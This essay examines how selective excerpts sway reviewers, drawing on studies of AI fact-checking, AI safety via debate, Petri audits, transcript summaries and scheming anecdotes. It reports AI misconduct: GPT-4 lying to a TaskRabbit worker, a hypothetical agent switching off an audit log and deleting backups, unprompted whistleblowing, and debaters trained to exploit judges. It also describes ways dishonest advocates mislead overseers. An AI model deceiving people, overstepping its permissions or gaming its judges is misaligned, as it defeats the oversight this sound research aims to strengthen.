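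Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. If most people who confess are guilty, an examiner who declared a match after every confession would usually be correct, but her report would add nothing to the confession the court already had. Withholding context may make an individual examiner wrong more often but improve the combined verdict, provided someone later combines the evidence properly. A lone reviewer whose verdict is final has to combine the evidence herself, so she needs the withheld context before she finishes.

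Withholding context also raises practical objections. Analysts need some facts to choose the right test, which is why Krane and colleagues gave that choice to the case manager. Separating the roles of analyst and case manager takes staff, and the case manager may accidentally reveal information. Laboratories also need help deciding what to reveal and when, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers a worksheet for this.

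### Showing fact-checkers less of an AI's work

An AI assistant may find useful evidence but then bias how a reviewer reads it by adding a verdict, much as a detective can by mentioning a confession. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an assistant's work people should see.

The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, copied relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. A program ensured that the quotations were verbatim. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most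 common verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without its help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

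The main experiment tested whether the AI could still help people with these hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different amounts of its work. One group had no assistance, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw combinations of the quotations with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw two complete write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. All ten groups could search the web themselves.

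Only the search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement, to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues give the unassisted figure as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The lower figure is the one they report with the statistical test, and it agrees with their separate results for sentences that the AI got right and wrong:

| What people saw | All hard sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
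|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with only a confidence score. The verdict alone had no statistically clear effect on how people did on the sentences the AI got wrong. People who saw only search results were 68.7% accurate, about the same as those with no help, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have helped. The opposing write-ups didn't cause over-reliance, but accuracy in that group was only 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much to read.

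Neither warnings nor the offer of higher pay prevented over-reliance. Everyone who had assistance had read that it could be misleading and that they should be critical of it. In a follow-up, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed it when it was wrong.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Quotations did significantly better than no assistance, the opposing write-ups, and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other forms of help. The researchers also compared nine forms of help with the same baseline, so even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ from the baseline as clearly as quotations did. The evidence of harm from showing the reasoning and verdict is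 much stronger.

In a later round, people from the same pool had improved with practice, and those without assistance were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences. The quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the complete output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This makes the study's best overall result harder to interpret. Between the two rounds, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Combining a majority vote of those ratings with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using the original unassisted ratings. But many of the newer raters may have had practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the gain. In the later round, practised raters without help brought the combined figure to 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.5% with quotations.

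The study supports showing people an AI's evidence without its conclusions, at least while they are learning a task. It doesn't show that people can judge well from quotations alone, because raters who doubted a quotation could search the web for more evidence. The fact-checker had also searched for evidence for and against each claim, which someone selecting evidence for one side, such as the vendor, would not do.

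### When the evidence is always available

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explanations did not make participants more likely to accept a wrong verdict, which at first seems to contradict Jain's results. Each of the 208 crowd workers assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

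In Warren's study, people accepted wrong AI verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could easily be due to chance. Jain's and Warren's results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Jain's unassisted group saw no AI verdict, while everyone in Warren's study saw one. Warren's results suggest that an explanation does little additional harm once people have the verdict and the evidence. They can't show how much the evidence helped, since every group had it.

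Nearly two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people clicked links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped. But explanations made people less thorough. 83% of those without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

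Warren and colleagues also withheld the names of the documents' sources, to stop familiar names from swaying people, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants wished they had the names. Some tried to guess the sources from the style, or trusted a document because it contained statistics. A source's reliability affects how much its statements prove, so its name meets the test for relevant context, even though it may also trigger prejudice. Hiding the name led some people to rely on worse clues. Describing the source's expertise and interests briefly, without naming it, might have worked better.

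Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on selective evidence, or on evidence taken out of context, could be highly persuasive. Their participants often noticed when an explanation disagreed with the documents, but they had only two documents to check and might have missed such disagreements in longer ones.

One of the eight claims came from this kind of misuse of evidence. It said that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. An online meme had taken this from a passage which said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Someone who saw only the meme's quotation would have had no reason to doubt it. Showing reviewers the evidence without a verdict keeps the AI's conclusion from influencing them, but they can still be misled by how the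 AI chose the evidence.

### Irrelevant text and language models

Language models are also vulnerable to irrelevant material. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems and found that the models of the time solved far fewer of them. Current models are much better at mathematics, so that result is mainly of historical interest. But a reviewer's task is harder in one respect, because the irrelevant parts of a long record often resemble the relevant ones. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that distraction is strongest when the irrelevant text closely resembles the text the model needs.

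Their own experiment shows when removing the rest of a document helps. They used 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, averaging about 18,000 tokens each. A model received one finding from a paper's abstract and had to locate the matching hypothesis in the body, then the statistical result that supported it. The model saw either the full text or a few paragraphs that a program had selected.

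The table shows average scores for four models. The score combines the share of the model's extractions that were correct with the share of the correct answer it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model saw | Hypothesis | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 paragraphs, simple search | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 paragraphs, simple search | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 paragraphs, best selection method | 0.50 | 0.29 |
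| Only the correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Models given five paragraphs from a simple search were better at finding the hypothesis than models given the full text, but worse at finding the statistical result. This is probably because authors restate a hypothesis in several parts of a paper, so a rough search is likely to find one version, and leaving out the rest removes many similar sentences. A particular statistical result may appear only once, and if the search misses that paragraph, the model can't recover it. Models given excerpts chosen by a program trained for the task did better on both than models given the full text.

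Gemini 2.5 Flash was an important exception to the averages. It scored 0.35 on statistical results with the full text, but only 0.16 with five paragraphs from the simple search and 0.30 with the best selection. It was the best of the four models at finding these results in a full paper, so selection could help it less and could still remove text it needed. All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may also gain less from having text removed. But even when given only the correct paragraph, the models averaged just 0.52 on statistical results, so they had trouble extracting the numbers as well as finding them. The scores are approximate because they rely on automated matching, and the researchers had removed all tables from the papers.

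How safely a transcript can be shortened depends on how often it repeats the information a reviewer needs. A user's overall goal may come up dozens of times in a long job, so a short selection will probably include it. But an order to delete Tuesday's backup might appear only once, on page 6. A program that shortens transcripts should therefore search all of the text for instructions before removing anything.

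## When opposing advocates choose the quotations

In the database case, a defender of the agent would have had good reason to search the transcript for the administrator's order. If an accuser had quoted the three flagged sentences and the defender had replied with page 6, the engineer would still have read only excerpts, but those excerpts would have included what she needed.

In economic theory, competition between opposing advocates can bring out the truth if both can search the same source. AI researchers have tested this idea in the hope that it will let people supervise systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge. The usual comparison is a consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer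 is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, so most people already use AI this way.

### Why a judge might need to see very little

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one said the most useful true things. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

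If the claim holds, the judge needs to check only the point on which the two sides disagree. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice says that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't test every number, but Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about ten divisions they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test that number. Since Bob can always trace the error, Alice does best to give the right total.

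Few questions about a transcript divide so neatly. Whether an agent meant to hide something depends on many small clues, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that when an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, attacking one piece is less likely to settle it. A dishonest debater may also be able to hide the error. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020, in which one side builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest side can't find a short, simple reply.

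The advocates must also be unable to fake what they show the judge. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. In debates about a text, verified quotes let the judge see actual passages from it.

### Digits seen a few pixels at a time

Irving and colleagues tested the idea using single pixels as excerpts. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One named the right digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel to a judge that couldn't see the picture. The judge was an image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels. Every pixel was real, so the program that named the wrong digit could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

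The table shows how often the judge was right. In one version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column are impressive but hard to compare with those for random pixels, because the judge only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. (The liar did get to use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.) The middle column is a fairer comparison because the judge chose among all ten digits. There, the judge was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate than with random pixels, even though a liar had picked half of the pixels the judge saw.

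Liars did especially well at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Debaters who can only quote have the same problem. If the agent's accuser claimed that somebody had forbidden it to touch the backups, its defender could not quote the absence of such an order.

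The 2018 experiment did not compare two advocates with one. In August 2026, another group of researchers published a version that did, using six sets of images and a judge that saw 4 of 36 squares. They first used a judge trained only on random squares. A highly capable single advocate could find squares that made a wrong answer look right to this judge. When the advocate had a rival, it settled on the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often, depending on the images.

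Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained judges on the squares that advocates actually chose. When the judge also knew which digit the advocate was claiming, it was right 94.4% of the time with a single advocate and 94.1% in the best form of debate. These judges had learned to accept most of the advocate's claims but caught enough lies that the advocate usually did best by telling the truth.

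So a rival protected a naive judge from a skilled selector, but was hardly needed when the judge had learned how the selector behaved. This fits the vendor example, in which a reviewer who knows the selection rule can correct for it. But the judges learned from thousands of images with known answers, and an engineer reviewing transcripts will seldom get that kind of practice. The task was also easier with images than it would be with text, because even random squares reveal something about a picture, while random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

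### Quoting from a story the judge can't read

Most debate experiments with text use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Researchers choose a hard question about a science-fiction story of roughly 20 pages, and keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short verified quotes. Because the story is fiction, the judge can't answer from general knowledge.

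The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole text choose correctly. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

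Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Their judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Unlike the judges in the two-turn study, they couldn't see the story at all. Michael and colleagues think these differences, along with longer debates, explain why they found a benefit and the earlier studies didn't. Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters, with both people and models as judges.

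The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. In the consultancies, the single advocate defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | No text or advocates | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates and judges | – | 74% | 84% | about 92% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI advocates, human judges | – | 80% | 78% | about 92% |
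| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92% |

The accuracy figures for people who read the full text are estimates, since neither team had its own judges read the stories. People judging debates between good advocates still came surprisingly close to those estimates.

The second row is an exception because GPT-4, the model that Michael and colleagues used, was bad at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. An opposing advocate is therefore most useful when a lone advocate would be good at misleading the judge.

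Khan and colleagues made advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. As persuasiveness rose, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This result is probably the strongest argument for debate, since models are likely to keep getting more persuasive. In a later test on a wider range of tasks, the trend in debates was the same but much weaker.

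The mistakes also show what a rival adds. Michael and colleagues examined roughly 25 wrong verdicts from each format. In 52% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest advocate, a problem that Khan and colleagues also found. In 46% of those from debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. An opponent has a reason to look for what the other side left out but won't always find it. In another 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. (A single verdict could have several faults.)

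In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had also stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could reply. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy improvement.

### How much of the benefit comes from hiding the text?

These experiments may make debate look better than it is. The judges began with no knowledge of the story, so almost any genuine quotation could teach them something and help them do better than a judge with no text. Khan and colleagues also tested model judges with quotations, arguments or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side defending the wrong answer. Much of debate's benefit seems to come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from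 the exchange of arguments.

The amount of text revealed can't explain why judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, while human consultants revealed 5.8%. The higher accuracy in debates is the best evidence in these studies that an opposing advocate can correct for selective quotation, but it is not conclusive. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers introduced consultancies about four months after they began collecting debates, when the mix of participants had changed.

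The consultancies are also a problem, because few people would rely on an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared the formats on nine tasks, with models in every role. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, while the other six hid nothing and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and questions about images.

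Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden article, it also beat having the judge guess without the article, except when the judge was the weakest model. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. An engineer with time to read a short transcript should probably read it, and a debate makes more sense when the transcript is millions of words long.

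Kenton and colleagues also had the consultant defend the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could have matched that accuracy by always believing it. Judges were more accurate overall with this consultant than in a debate where one debater chose its side in the same way. But judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones.

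Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A company that wants as many correct verdicts as possible might do well to trust one reliable model. If its main worry is a rare but serious deception, it has a stronger reason to pay for an opposing advocate.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

More recent experiments have tested debate without a secret text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as how US policy affected supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

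Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate result is encouraging because the judges had to overcome their own beliefs. But the debate group started well below 50%, which left it more room to improve, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. With roughly 100 people per condition, that gap could easily be chance.

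Combining verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several people who had read the same debate, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. This suggests that a company with several reviewers should collect their verdicts separately.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The contrast between people and models in the paper's title partly reflects their starting points, since people began near chance while the stronger models already knew most of the answers and had little to gain. None of these judges had verified quotes, so they had to decide mainly on the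 arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong prior views, including some who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and some who were sceptical of it. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong about a claim and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy, about twice as much as after a debate.

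A critic can also fail to help because the judge doesn't check what it says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. All three models could see the problem and the solution. The critic was free to agree, so neither the first model nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

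Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, although one gain shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the split. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, with or without a critic. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, this share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge had started summarising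 the dispute instead of examining the solution. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But a company could easily test both conditions on its own judges before relying on a critic.

A single opening criticism gave the whole benefit of debate, so the procedure needs only a solution, one criticism and a verdict, without later rounds. If the same is true of excerpts, one serious search for contrary evidence might help more than a long argument about the passages already quoted. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this, since their judges could see everything.

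### Judges swayed by presentation

An opposing advocate can correct a misleading selection only if the judge responds to the correction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily presentation can interfere with that response. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side opened with true facts from the story that suited its case, and the 369 human judges never saw the story.

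In most of the debates, one side also used a persuasive trick. It might make its argument longer, add technical jargon, use faulty logic, or return repeatedly to a point it had introduced early on. The other side's words stayed the same. Across all four tricks, judges moved towards the side that used one by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show that any particular trick worked.

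The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt at persuasion, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But training a system to win debates would select arguments in a similar way, because it would reward whatever changed verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

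Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether or not that speaker was right. This could be a strong effect of speaking order, or the first speakers may have had stronger cases, since there were only four stories and the same side spoke first in every version of a given story. Reversing the order within each story would have separated these two explanations.

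Judges who noticed which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. It isn't clear that telling people to look for physical evidence would help as much, because careful readers may have been more likely to do so anyway, but the instruction would be easy to test. For an agent's transcript, the equivalent would be to look at the commands the agent ran before considering what either side says about its motives.

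### When a few fact-checks make the judge worse

An experiment published in April 2026 found that letting the judge check a few of the advocates' statements did more harm than good.

The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly old open model, read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It couldn't read the description and had no verified quotes, but it could ask another model that had the description whether the text supported a particular statement. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed".

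The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | – |

With two checks, the larger judge was wrong in 30 debates instead of 6. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

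The first was a misleading "no". In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text said that the body had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checking model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". This kind of error makes an honest debater look dishonest over a minor detail. Misleading "no" answers accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

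The second was a true but irrelevant "yes". The judge picked one of the dishonest debater's true statements, had it confirmed, and concluded that the debater's whole case was stronger. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. A statement that would be true whichever side was right has a likelihood ratio of 1, so confirming it should not change how likely the judge thinks either side is to be right. In the database case, a check would confirm that the agent had switched off the audit log, which sounds damning but would be equally true if the agent had been following orders.

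The experimenter is cautious about both causes. A misleading "no" may be mostly a flaw in this checking model that a better one might avoid. The larger judge already made the second mistake less often, so stronger models may make it rarely. But the experimenter notes that people often misunderstand fact-checks and put too much trust in true but irrelevant statements, so better models may not remove the problem entirely.

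The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no means of checking anything, so checks could do little to improve its accuracy but could lower it considerably. Khan and colleagues had expected low accuracy without verified quotes, because a dishonest debater could simply invent a different story. Perhaps these debaters were poor liars, or the wrong answers were too easy to spot. With twenty checks, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but a judge that was still wrong 1.9% of the time would do the same almost half the time. The result is therefore no evidence that twenty checks are better than none, though it is reasonable evidence that they are better than two, since a judge that was wrong 9.4% of the time would get through 39 debates without a mistake only about 2% of the time.

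The judge in this experiment had to choose what to check without having read the text, so it often chose badly. Irving and colleagues had suggested leaving that choice to the debaters. In a game they designed for people, two debaters describe a photograph that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. If he lets her claim stand, the judge can infer that it is true. In a debate about a transcript, each side could similarly be allowed to show the judge one passage of its choice. The opponent knows where the false statement is, and the judge would see the passage itself instead of a "yes" or "no". The agent's defender would need to open the transcript only once, at page 6.

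## Review systems that show only selected passages

Few organisations pay for a rival advocate, so in most review systems in use, a single selector picks the passages. The reviewer won't learn what it left out unless she can open the source and has a reason to.

### Who selects, and what the reviewer can open

In an audit with Petri, an open-source testing tool, a researcher describes in plain language a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and talks to the model under test, sometimes returning to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception. According to HackerNoon, the judge first extracts highlights and citations, then bases its analysis on them, which makes it less likely to invent details. A passage the judge doesn't highlight may therefore have little effect on the score,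 and the scores help determine which transcripts a person reads. The person can open any transcript but has little reason to open one scored as harmless.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so a lot depends on these choices. Anthropic recommends combining the scores with careful reading of the transcripts, which is good advice but leaves open which transcripts to read. The list of test situations is another filter, because a behaviour that none of them provokes never reaches the judge. Anthropic's 2025 pilot used 111 situations, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version developed with the UK AI Security Institute, includes more than 170.

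Some systems replace passages with summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short sections of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could check each step without reading the book, and could trace an event in the final summary back to the original text. But people who had read the books gave only about 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, which was about the average for a human-written summary. Current models can read a whole book at once, but a reviewer facing millions of words may still need summaries of summaries. A detail left out of the first summaries can't reappear in later ones. If the first summary of the database transcript included only "the administrator gave instructions for the move", every later summary would omit the order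 to delete Tuesday's backup.

Transcripts of depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial, can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check AI summaries of them. A model extracts a list of facts from the testimony, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click on a fact to see the testimony behind it. The tool also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The tool marked the citation as insufficient because the cited testimony included the amount but didn't mention life insurance.

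Showing the lawyer what the summary left out is a very good idea, but a model also wrote the list of facts. If a fact is missing from both the list and the summary, the lawyer would see no warning, and might trust the summary more because the tool flagged nothing. Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine depositions, averaging about 3,760 lines each, but have not reported a test with lawyers.

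Content moderators often can't open the source of an excerpt. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so its moderators depend on what users report. ProPublica reported in 2021 that when a user reported a message, moderators received it along with the four before it. The user therefore chooses the excerpt, and may be involved in the quarrel. Someone could insult a person and then report the angry reply, and moderators wouldn't see the insult if it came more than four messages before the reply. Giving moderators the whole conversation would weaken the privacy that encryption is meant to provide.

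*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its tool for evaluating papers, grant proposals and similar documents requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, with excerpts supporting each of the AI's points and links to the source. This keeps the AI's choice of passages from shaping reviewers' first opinions, but it saves little reading because they must first assess the document themselves. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one paper and did not measure whether it made reviewers more accurate.

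### Striking transcripts as evidence

Passages that reviewers find alarming often end up in papers and news stories as evidence about AI in general. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of the signing imitated or responded to the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and attributes human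 motives to models too readily.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had told a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. The anecdote left out details that appeared in fuller accounts: researchers had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit and done its browsing for it. Without those details, many people thought the AI had come up with the plan and carried it out itself. The model did lie to the worker, but the fuller accounts remove much of the evidence that it acted on its own initiative.

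Anecdotes also don't show how common a behaviour is. If models did something alarming once in every million transcripts, a search as large as Anthropic's, which covered 481 million, would find about 480 examples. Those could fill a long report even though the behaviour was rare.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that individual cases of concerning behaviour are informative whatever the average scores are, and deserve further investigation. This is right when reviewers want to know whether a model can do something at all, since one genuine transcript refutes the claim that it never does. It is also sensible for rare but catastrophic behaviour, where serious harm could occur before anyone has a reliable estimate of the rate. But reviewers can learn little from a single transcript about how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it.

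Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how experiments can help explain an anecdote. In tests with Petri, models acting as agents inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing they found in company files. Someone who read only an excerpt from such a transcript might conclude that the model had a strong sense of right and wrong. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time. Removing the instructions that encouraged the model to act independently lowered GPT-5's average whistleblowing score from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, and the researchers suggest that familiar story patterns may have influenced the models more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. Summerfield and colleagues ask for this kind of control, and the anecdotes were useful because they prompted the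 experiment.

### What outside reviewers of AI companies see

The public also depends on excerpts when it judges AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a redacted version of an internal document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two parts of it.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

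Anthropic's rule is to redact text that invites misuse or is commercially sensitive, and a detailed example of a monitor failing could easily fall under it. Even an honest selector with no intention of flattering Anthropic would tend to remove evidence that the safeguards were weak and leave in evidence that they were strong. A public reader who knows the rule therefore has reason to be somewhat more sceptical of the sections on safeguards than of the rest.

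Jurkovic and colleagues also worked from a selection. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and improved some methodology but did not change its conclusions.

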